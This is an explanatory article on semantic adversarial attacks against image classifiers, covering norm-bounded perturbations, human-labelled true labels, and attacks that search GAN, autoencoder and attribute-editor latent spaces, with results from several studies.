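# Semantic adversarial attacks generated in the latent space of generative models

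## Adversarial examples, true labels and latent spaces

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as cat, stop sign or the digit 7. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier answer wrongly. In a semantic adversarial attack, the attacker changes something a person can see and name, such as hair colour, surface texture, pose or lighting, without changing the correct class. Some of these attacks find the change using a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new pictures resembling its training data. The attacker alters the internal variables from which the model makes a picture, rather than altering pixels directly. The set of all possible settings of those variables is the model's latent space.

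To tell whether an attack worked, a researcher needs the classifier's prediction, which takes milliseconds to get, and the true label, which is the class that competent human observers would give the image. For years, researchers studying adversarial examples could get the true label with almost no work because of the limit they placed on the attacker.

### The norm limit and its two jobs

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Call the list $x$ and the target classifier (the one the attacker tries to fool) $f$. The classic attack adds a second list $\delta$ and aims for $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$, subject to

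$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size. Any $\delta$ that meets the condition is a norm-bounded perturbation, and the pictures these perturbations can produce form the norm ball around $x$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every value in the picture may change by up to $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and $\ell_0$ counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) treats the choice of norm as a practical decision, since an attacker may prefer tiny changes to all input features ($\ell_\infty$) or changes to only a few of them ($\ell_1$). A common $\ell_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108.

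Finding a good $\delta$ is a matter of calculus. The fast gradient sign method, which dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step,

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer moves away from the correct label $y$. The formula pushes every pixel value by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind and pulls the result back into the norm ball after each one. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the classifier on pictures that such attacks produce.

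The limit $\epsilon$ seems a strange rule to impose on an attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred the rules behind more than fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker gets a random image and may change it by up to some $\epsilon$. The team looked for a real system where an attacker would need an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any $\ell_p$ norm.

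Two of the alternative rules that Gilmer and colleagues list are close to what semantic attacks assume. Under the first, the attacker is given a picture and may change anything as long as the content is preserved, so a photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Under the second, the attacker may submit any picture that shows, say, a cat.

Both rules give up the norm limit's reason for assuming that an altered image keeps its original label. If $x$ is labelled "horse" and $\delta$ is tiny, then $x+\delta$ presumably still shows a horse, so a benchmark can score an attack on ten thousand images without human judgement. Earlier work took the label as known for this reason, as Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* before they drop the limit.

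### Two definitions and an oracle

Song and colleagues state both the old notion and their new one with the help of an oracle $o$, a function that stands for human judgement. It assigns one of $K$ labels to every image in a set $\mathcal{O}$, which they take to be the images that look realistic to people. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of labelled test images inside $\mathcal{O}$. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

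$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

In words: some test image $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the classifier gets $x'$ right, people would give both images the same label, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples need far less:

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

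The first set is a subset of the second. The first definition requires $o(x') = o(x)$, but in practice researchers assume this follows from $\|x-x'\| \le \epsilon$ and do not check it.

The second set is very large and includes even ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call submitting unaltered images a "test set attack", and every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it because each makes some errors on its test set. The existence of unrestricted adversarial examples therefore means little. An attack is interesting if it finds them reliably, or finds them for classifiers that resist norm-bounded perturbations.

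It also has to show that $o(x)$ is what the attacker says it is. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Human judges had to look at every entry because there was no nearby labelled image to compare it with. An attack would count only if all the judges agreed that the picture was unambiguously one thing and the model confidently classified it as the other. The organisers planned to limit teams to ten attacks a day to limit the judges' work. Song and colleagues likewise paid crowd workers to label the pictures their attack generated.

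### When the label changes inside the norm ball

The labelling problem also arises in norm-bounded research. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the reverse of the usual attack. An invariance-based adversarial example $x^*$ lies within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified image $x$ and gets the same label from the classifier but a different one from the oracle, so $f(x^*) = f(x)$ but $o(x^*) \neq o(x)$. (The oracle can also reply that an image shows no class at all, and such images do not count.) An earlier paper by much the same team, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives the extreme case. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is perfectly robust to perturbations but useless, because its answer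 never changes.

Tramèr and colleagues start from a test image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. If the image is an 8, they search the training images of other digits for the one closest to it, perhaps a 3, after allowing small rotations and shifts that should not affect the label. For the $\ell_0$ version, they group the pixel differences between the two images into clusters and copy over only the clusters needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

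| Attack on MNIST digits | Images whose label people switched |
|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, automatic | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.3$, automatic | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.4$, automatic | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.4$, edited by hand | 88% |

One of the tested classifiers is mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). On the hundred automatically generated examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited digits, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same even for changes that alter the correct label.

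A smaller $\epsilon$ doesn't fully solve this. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest image with a different true label. The norm is misaligned with human judgement if some image with the same true label as $x$ lies farther away than $\epsilon^*$. Robustness within an $\epsilon$ up to $\epsilon^*$ then allows the classifier to err on the farther image, while robustness within a larger $\epsilon$ requires it to give the nearer image the label of $x$, which is wrong there. This misalignment is easy to produce in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, then add random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size to the original photograph, and the noise is imperceptible. They also prove that constructing a properly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since a nearest-neighbour rule would turn such a distance into such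 a classifier. Any attempt to let a generative model decide which images are equivalent risks a similar circularity.

An allowance of 0.4 is large, though, and digits are unusually easy to turn into one another. There is less evidence at commonly used limits, but it points the same way. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, on which a standard set of attacks at 8/255 had fooled their best model. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked images, and 727 failed a fairly lenient test of whether they still showed the labelled class. The three people were members of the research team, so the exact count should be treated with caution. They also labelled the unattacked versions, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked ones, so it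 is unlikely that the images were just too small to read.

Bartoldson and colleagues call all 727 images invalid, but the images have two different faults. In 39% of them, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model, and these pictures tend to show a clear object of that class. These images are valid in the sense that a person can confidently name a class for them, but they don't preserve the original label. The rest show no clear object, so they are invalid even in that sense. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows further examples at 8/255 on another defence. The attack made the model classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and the note argues that it partly changed what human viewers see too. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the opposite failure, in which large perturbations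 leave a model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

### Generators and latent codes

A norm ball can contain images whose true label has changed, and it excludes many whose true label has not. Semantic attacks use these excluded images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that realistic variations in images, which vision researchers call nuisances, do not fit the form $x+\delta$ with a small $\delta$. Attackers therefore need another way to describe the images they may use, and a generative model provides one.

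A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator $g$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into a picture $g(z)$. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator can't. An attacker mostly cares about the generator.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has an encoder, which compresses a photograph into a latent code (strictly, a probability distribution over codes). Its decoder serves as the generator and rebuilds the photograph from the code. A diffusion model uses a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures. It generates a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it over many steps. Here, "generator" refers to the whole sampling process, and the latent code may be the starting noise, an array as large as the picture. Stable Diffusion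 and related systems run the process on a smaller array, which a decoder then expands, so an attacker can intervene in more than one place.

Many generators can also be conditioned on an instruction, which may be a class $y$ or, in diffusion models, a line of text. When the instruction is a class, the picture becomes $g(z,y)$ and $y$ is called the conditioning label. With an ideal generator, the true label $o(g(z,y))$ would equal $y$ for every code $z$. A real generator conditioned on the class 4 will sometimes produce what most people read as a 9, so the conditioning label is only a prediction of the true label.

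Conditioning produces new pictures, but to edit an existing photograph, the attacker first needs a code from which the generator can reproduce it. Finding that code is called inversion. A VAE's encoder supplies the code directly. With a GAN, the attacker usually starts from a guess and adjusts $z$ until $g(z)$ resembles the photograph. With a diffusion model, the attacker can run the sampling steps backwards, from picture to noise. The reproduction is rarely exact, so inversion may account for part of the difference between the photograph and its edited version.

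BigGAN, a GAN trained on the thousand-class ImageNet collection, gives a sense of scale. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, use a version whose latent code has 128 numbers, with a further vector for the class. Its output is a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. Since 128 numbers have to account for nearly everything that varies among pictures of a class, each of them tends to affect a large part of the image. For a small step $\Delta$ in latent space,

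$$g(z+\Delta) \approx g(z) + J_g(z)\,\Delta ,$$

where the matrix $J_g$ records how strongly each latent variable moves each pixel value. Nothing in the training forces its entries to be small. If a step turns an animal's head slightly, every edge of the head moves, and the pixel norm registers a large change for the same reason that it does when a picture shifts by one pixel.

A small latent step doesn't guarantee an unchanged label either. Reznik and colleagues let the class vector split its weight between two classes, such as lion and golden retriever, so their pictures have no single conditioning label and people have to judge what they show. They keep the length of $z$ at or below 11.5 so that the search stays near the codes used in training, which typically have a length of about 11.3. They then showed the pictures to 60 participants. Seventeen classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded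 perturbations, none of which was used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures came from a search for disagreement between other robust classifiers, so the gap is not evidence about ordinary photographs. It does suggest that classifiers can be robust inside a norm ball and still make many errors on generated images.

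### Hidden activations are a different latent space

Some authors also use "latent" for the target classifier's hidden activations, the numbers that its middle layers compute from a picture. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines latent-space attacks as the manipulation of such intermediate representations. Under that heading it includes LatentPoison, which alters the codes of a VAE; LAFEAT, which uses gradients of the classifier's hidden features to construct its attack; and latent adversarial training, a defence that perturbs hidden layers during training.

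An attacker who changes a generator's latent code always gets an image, good or bad, that a person can label. Changing a classifier's hidden activations instead gives only a different set of numbers inside the classifier, and possibly no image would produce them. The attacker must still search for pixels that do, and an oracle has nothing to label until that search succeeds.

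## Searching a GAN for whole images that fool a classifier

A GAN's generator turns almost any latent code into a picture, so an attacker can search for codes whose pictures the target classifier gets wrong. It is hard to keep the search among codes whose pictures still have the intended true label. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start with a real image and look for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer. Song and colleagues start with a random code and pay people to label the resulting pictures.

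### Searching around a real image

Zhao and colleagues train a GAN on unlabelled images. They then train a third network, the inverter $h$, which takes an image and returns a latent code. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|g(h(x))-x\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z-h(g(z))\| ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $\lambda = 1$ for images. The left-hand term grows if a real image comes back altered after a trip through the latent space. The right-hand term grows if a random code comes back altered after a trip through image space, which keeps the inverter's codes close to the kind used to train the generator.

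For an image $x$, the attack looks for

$$x^*=g(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-h(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

The attack searches for the picture whose code is closest to $h(x)$, the code of $x$, among all pictures that the classifier labels differently from $x$. The simple version draws 5,000 random codes close to $h(x)$, generates a picture from each and runs the classifier on them. If the label never changes, the attacker widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Once some pictures change the label, the attacker keeps the one with the closest code. A faster version starts with a wide range and repeatedly halves it, and it gets similar results about four times as quickly. Both versions need only the classifier's labels, so they also work on models without gradients, such as random forests (collections of decision trees).

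The condition compares the classifier's label for the new image with $f(x)$, its label for the real image, not with its label for the reconstruction $g(h(x))$. If the inverter is so inaccurate that the classifier already mislabels the reconstruction, the search succeeds at distance zero, without any edit. Zhao and colleagues note that the inverter's accuracy matters and that adjusting its latent code further improves the results.

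On MNIST they attacked a small random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and LeNet, an early convolutional network, with 98.71%. Some of the changes are easy to describe, such as dimming the vertical stroke of a 5, which made LeNet answer 3. They also attacked a classifier that tells churches from towers in small photographs with only 71.3% accuracy. To change its answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in some cases turned a tree into a tower, which made "tower" a reasonable answer.

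Zhao and colleagues use the latent distance $\|z^*-h(x)\|$ as a measure of robustness. Across 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and fooling LeNet took the larger change on 78% of the digits. Among 80 neural networks of varying size and training, those with higher test accuracy tended to take larger changes to fool. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance could be used to rank classifiers even without labelled test data.

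The same trend makes the pictures less reliable as adversarial examples. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes small latent changes preserve the class, and that large ones can produce a picture that looks like another class. A perfect classifier's prediction changes only where the true label changes, so the nearest code that changes the prediction always gives a picture of another class or of nothing recognisable. The better the target classifier, the farther the search has to go, and the more likely it is to return a picture that the classifier has labelled correctly. A large latent distance may still be a fair sign of a good classifier, but it also makes it less likely that the picture has kept its original label.

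Zhao and colleagues asked people about the realism and resemblance of the adversarial images but not which digit each one showed, so their human evaluation doesn't establish whether the images still show the original digits. They took 20 digits, made one adversarial version of each against a random forest and one against LeNet, and collected 13 responses per question. Respondents said that 88% of the random-forest versions looked handwritten, against 71% of the LeNet versions, and 87% of the time they judged the random-forest version closer to the original. They also found the changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time.

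### Generating an image from scratch

Song and colleagues use an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) because they need a generator that can produce images of a requested class. They don't start from a real image, so no inversion is needed. During the GAN's training, an extra network $c$ learns to classify both real and generated images, and training rewards the generator when $c$ assigns its image to the requested class. The attacker has full access to the target classifier, including its gradients.

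Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people label $y_s$ (the source class) and the target classifier labels $y_t$. The attack keeps the conditioning label fixed at $y_s$ and adjusts the code $z$ to minimise a total loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the sum of three terms. The first counts in full, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ multiply the other two:

$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log f\big(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\big),$$

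$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log c\big(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\big).$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the target classifier's confidence in label $y$, and $m$ is the number of latent variables. $\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier's confidence in the wrong label rises. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the search near a random starting code $z^0$ by penalizing any distance beyond $\epsilon$ that a latent variable moves. A decent generator will probably draw $y_s$ correctly at a random code, so staying nearby should help to preserve the label. This term also adds variety, since without it the search might end at the same picture every time. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier $c$ gives more confidence to $y_s$. Song and colleagues hope that $c$ and $f$ make mostly unrelated mistakes. If so, a picture that fools $f$ but that $c$ classifies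 as $y_s$ probably does show $y_s$.

The search itself runs as follows.

1. Draw a random code $z^0$ and set $z=z^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $z$ and take a step that lowers the loss. Repeat this 100 to 500 times, depending on the dataset.
3. Generate the picture and get the target classifier's label for it.
4. If the label is $y_t$, keep the picture. If not, go back to step 1 with a new random code.

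For an untargeted attack, any label other than $y_s$ will do.

Step 4 discards any picture that fails to fool the classifier, so every picture that reaches the human labellers has already fooled it. Each success rate in the paper is therefore the share of those pictures that people still assign to $y_s$. It measures label preservation and doesn't account for how many random starts the search used.

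The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were both 100 in the attacks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). In all the MNIST attacks, $\lambda_2$ was 0, so the auxiliary classifier, which had helped to train the generator, played no part in the search. The true label of an MNIST picture therefore depended on the conditioning label and on closeness to the starting code. The attacks on certified defences, the paper's most striking result, were all on MNIST.

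Why should a short move in latent space be enough to fool a classifier? Song and colleagues answer with a linear approximation. If the classifier's score for a generated picture is roughly $w^\top z+b$, then moving every latent variable by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The sum gets larger as the number of latent variables grows, just as the effect of the fast gradient sign method grows with the number of pixels. (They also argue that the generator is less likely to err than the classifier, but under much stronger assumptions.)

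An optional extra adds pixel noise to the generated picture:

$$g(z,y_s)+\epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The array $\tau$ has one entry per pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with $z$. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. Song and colleagues expect noise of this size not to change the label. This is optimistic on MNIST, because an automatic attack by Tramèr and colleagues later changed the label people gave to 21% of digits under the same limit of 0.3. However, the human labellers judged the images with the noise included, so the reported rates don't depend on this assumption.

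The older attacks are a special case of the version with noise. If the AC-GAN is replaced with a generator that simply returns the $z$-th test image of class $y_s$, the code is fixed at its starting value, and $\lambda_2$ is set to 0, then only the noise can change, and the method is close to projected gradient descent.

### What the labellers confirmed

Song and colleagues recruited labellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers saw each picture and chose a class, or "N/A" if the picture looked illegitimate or fitted no class. The majority vote became the true label. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time, so the workers were evidently paying attention. The team used only digits and CelebA's female and male labels because it considered CIFAR-10 too ambiguous to label this way.

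The first targets were two certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. Both come with a proof that, for many MNIST images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the classifier's answer. For each defence, the search produced 1,000 untargeted pictures of each digit, without pixel noise. The workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the pictures made against the first defence and 88.8% against the second.

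The digit 1 was a clear exception. Workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the supposed 1s against the two defences. The next worst digit, 7, reached about 81% against both, and 8 reached about 96%. Perhaps a single stroke needs little change to become a 7 or a meaningless mark. The classifier may have been right about some of the images that workers rejected, but an attacker who trusted the conditioning label would have counted them all as successes.

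The paper compares these rates with the highest rate that a norm-bounded attack could achieve at a bound of 0.1, which is 35.0% for the first defence and 5.8% for the second. The two sets of rates have different denominators, since the 5.8% is a share of ordinary digits, including those on which an attack would fail, whereas the 88.8% is a share of pictures already selected for fooling the classifier. The comparison shows that confirmed errors are easy to collect in large numbers, but not that the classifier is wrong on 88.8% of the images an attacker might try.

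The results don't break the certificates either. A certificate for a particular 7 guarantees that the classifier will give the same answer for every image within 0.1 of that 7. Suppose the search produces a picture that people read as a 7 and the classifier labels a 9. The picture must be more than 0.1 away from every correctly classified, certified 7, because the classifier would otherwise have labelled it a 7. The certificates for those 7s therefore don't apply to it. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the defences, because their attack goes beyond what the certificates cover. Their pictures do show how many legible digits lie outside the certified distance from all such examples.

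An attacker could also get past a certified defence by allowing larger pixel changes. To compare this with the generated images, the team raised the limit for projected gradient descent to 0.31 against the first defence and 0.2 against the second, which brought its success rates to 86.0% and 83.5%. Workers then saw an adversarial image next to a random real digit and had to pick out the fake, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. Among attacks on the first defence, they spotted 92.9% of the images with large pixel changes and 76.8% of the generated ones. For the second, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits therefore looked more realistic, though workers still spotted most of them.

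The second group of targets had undergone adversarial training. These attacks were targeted, with 100 pictures for every pair of source and target class.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Accuracy on real images | Success of norm-bounded attack | Generated images, no noise | Generated images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
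| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The norm-bounded attacks are included only to indicate how robust each network is. They were untargeted, and the same difference in how rates were calculated applies to them. The SVHN network was not very robust to begin with. Pixel noise made no consistent difference.

Many of the majority votes were also not unanimous. All five workers agreed on only about half of the adversarial pictures, with some variation between datasets. Brown and colleagues planned to require unanimous judges for their contest, a standard that roughly half of these pictures would fail. The test on real digits had gone very well, so the disagreement probably comes from the pictures and not from careless workers.

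### Weak transfer to other networks

Song and colleagues also tested whether the generated digits were hard for classifiers in general. They took the MNIST images they had generated to fool the Madry network, removed those whose intended label the workers had rejected, and gave the rest to five other classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real digits | Generated images, no noise | Generated images, with noise |
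|---|---|---|---|
| Madry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues' certified defence | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong's certified defence | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The Madry network gets all of these pictures wrong because they were made to fool it. Without noise, the three uncertified networks each get well over 90% of them right, including 95.1% for the one with the same architecture as the Madry network but ordinary training. Most of the pictures exploit errors specific to the network under attack, so an attacker without access to a target network's gradients would gain little from using pictures made to fool a different network. The certified networks do worse, but one of them was also the least accurate on real digits.

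The paper's introduction reports that the attack cuts the accuracy of a certified classifier by 35.2% without knowing its architecture. This is the drop from 98.2% to 63.0% in the last row, which required pixel noise of up to 0.3, three times the certified limit. The latent search alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 14 points.

Weak transfer makes the attack less useful, but it supports the human labels. If many of these pictures looked more like the target class than the source class, independently trained networks would be unlikely to match the workers' labels this often.

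### Attacks with few queries

A real attacker often has no access to the classifier's gradients and pays for every query. The simple search of Zhao and colleagues, which makes 5,000 queries each time it widens the search by 0.01, would need about 800,000 queries to reach the average distance at which LeNet's prediction changed. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) presents a later method, Latent-HSJA, which uses at most 20,000 queries and needs only the classifier's top label. That many queries would cost $20 at the price the paper quotes for Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service.

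Latent-HSJA starts with two photographs of faces. The source photograph shows the person whom the final picture should resemble, and the target photograph shows someone whom the classifier already recognises as the target class. An encoder turns both into codes $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{trg}}$ for StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces detailed faces from 18 vectors of 512 numbers each. The attack then solves

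$$\min_{z}\ \|z-z_{\text{src}}\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(z))=y_t .$$

The attack begins at $z_{\text{trg}}$, where the condition already holds, and moves towards $z_{\text{src}}$. A binary search along this path finds the point where the classifier's label flips. The attack then queries random codes around that point to estimate which direction leads back into the target class, steps in that direction, and searches towards the source again. This procedure comes from HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which does the same with pixels.

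The attack keeps the target label throughout, so its success rate is 100% by construction, and it is judged by how closely the result resembles the source. Na and colleagues measured this with a face-similarity score, where higher is better, and with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. On a classifier that labels faces as male or female, the latent attack reached a similarity score of 0.794 after 1,000 queries, against 0.621 for the pixel version. The pixel version had overtaken it by 10,000 queries and led by 0.886 to 0.828 at 20,000. The latent attack's scores also somewhat overstate its resemblance to the source, because they compare the final image with the source's reconstruction $g(z_{\text{src}})$ and so leave out whatever the inversion changed.

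Na and colleagues also report success on Clarifai's celebrity recognition, but they did not have people label the faces. Human labels matter more for this attack than for most because it moves from one person's face toward another's, or from a man's face toward a woman's, and stops about where the classifier's output changes. An image from the middle of that path may well look like neither person, or like the target, and we can't tell which from a similarity score of 0.8.

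Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, set out to remove the inversion error. They replace the GAN with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, and add only the difference between two rebuilt images to the original photograph $x_0$:

$$x_{\text{final}}=x_0+g(z)-g(z_{\text{src}}).$$

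If $z=z_{\text{src}}$, the output is the original photograph, even if the GAN reconstructs it poorly. The search moves along a semicircle between $z_{\text{src}}$ and the current code on the classifier's boundary. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to $z_{\text{src}}$ as the current code is, so the latent change never grows.

Khine and colleagues also claim that the method raises the dimension of the search space from $k$, the number of latent variables, to as many as $2k$. Their theorem covers all differences $g(a)-g(b)$ in which both codes can vary. But in an attack the photograph fixes $z_{\text{src}}$, so the reachable images are the autoencoder's outputs shifted by a constant, and their dimension is still at most $k$. The shift does make this set include the original photograph.

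The measured gains are still large. On a standard ImageNet classifier, the untargeted attack reached an average $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8 from the original after 5,000 queries, compared with 8.6 for the pixel version of HSJA. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the distances were 12.8 and 21.6, respectively. The comparison with Latent-HSJA is less reliable. For the male/female task, the Latent-HSJA figures are identical to those Na and colleagues published for a classifier they had trained themselves, and the two papers describe the similarity score differently.

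Khine and colleagues describe their images as indistinguishable to human observers, but they base this on automatic similarity measures, not a human study. The claim is believable for the untargeted attack, where a distance of 2.8 spread over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet picture is about 2 levels out of 255 per value. But a change that small is hardly semantic in the sense of altering something a person can see and name. The true label probably survives because the change is so small, as in a norm-bounded attack.

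## Editing named attributes of a photograph

A search through all of a GAN's latent variables can change anything in a picture, and the attacker finds out what changed only by looking at the result. An attribute editor offers more control. It is a generator that takes a photograph $x$ and a short vector $a$, whose entries stand for named attributes such as eyeglasses or age, and returns an edited photograph $G(x,a)$. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) keep the photograph and the editor fixed and search only for an attribute vector that fools the target classifier. They search over one to six attributes, whereas Latent-HSJA searches over 9,216 numbers.

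### Searching over attributes

Let $y$ be the photograph's label and $s_i$ the classifier's score for class $i$. The attack minimises

$$L(a)=\max\Big\{0,\; s_y\big(G(x,a)\big)-\max_{i\neq y}s_i\big(G(x,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The loss is the classifier's score for the original label minus its highest score for any other label, so it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. It modifies a loss by Carlini and Wagner, whose attack on pixels also penalises the size of the perturbation. Here, the editing model restricts the attacker instead.

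To improve $a$, the attacker computes how the loss depends on each pixel value of the edited picture $\tilde x=G(x,a)$ and passes this gradient back through the editor:

$$\nabla_a L=J_a^\top\,\nabla_{\tilde x}L .$$

The matrix $J_a$ contains the rate at which each pixel value changes with each attribute. The attacker takes a small step in $a$, generates a new picture and repeats. This requires the gradients of both networks, but neither network's weights change.

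Joshi and colleagues try two kinds of editor. One is the Fader Network, an autoencoder whose decoder receives the attribute values along with the code. During training, an additional network learns to predict the attribute from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The decoder must therefore rely on the attribute value it receives, so a user can adjust that value like a slider. Fader Networks with several attributes are hard to train, so they also build cascades, in which each single-attribute network edits the output of the one before. The search adjusts all the attribute values in a cascade together.

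The other editor comes from *AttGAN* (2017). During training, a classifier checks whether the edited picture has the requested attributes, and a reconstruction task trains the editor to preserve everything else. The training doesn't try to remove the attributes from the code.

### Results on a gender classifier

The target classifier labels CelebA faces as male or female, with 99.7% accuracy on the test set. Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 of the test photographs. For comparison, they tried ten random attribute vectors on each photograph and kept the one that gave the classifier the highest loss.

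| Editor | Attributes | Accuracy after optimised edits | Accuracy after worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Fader Network | age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader Network | nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader Network | eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Fader Network | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Fader Network | eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3% | 87% |
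| Cascade | eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| Cascade | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN | eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, random edits rarely fool the classifier, so the editor's imperfect reconstruction of the photograph can't explain much of the attack's success. With AttGAN, random edits often fool the classifier, and in the five-attribute case they do so far more often than optimised edits. The gradient search evidently missed many successful edits, so 70.4% is a poor estimate of how well the classifier resists this editor.

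Joshi and colleagues conclude that more editable attributes make a stronger attack. In principle, adding an attribute can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can leave it alone and still make every edit that was available before. The measurements don't consistently support the conclusion. Adding eyebrows to the AttGAN attack lowered accuracy by 31 points, but ten random edits without eyebrows had already produced a stronger attack. The cascade with eyeglasses, age and nose shape left the classifier more accurate (18%) than the nose editor alone did (14%).

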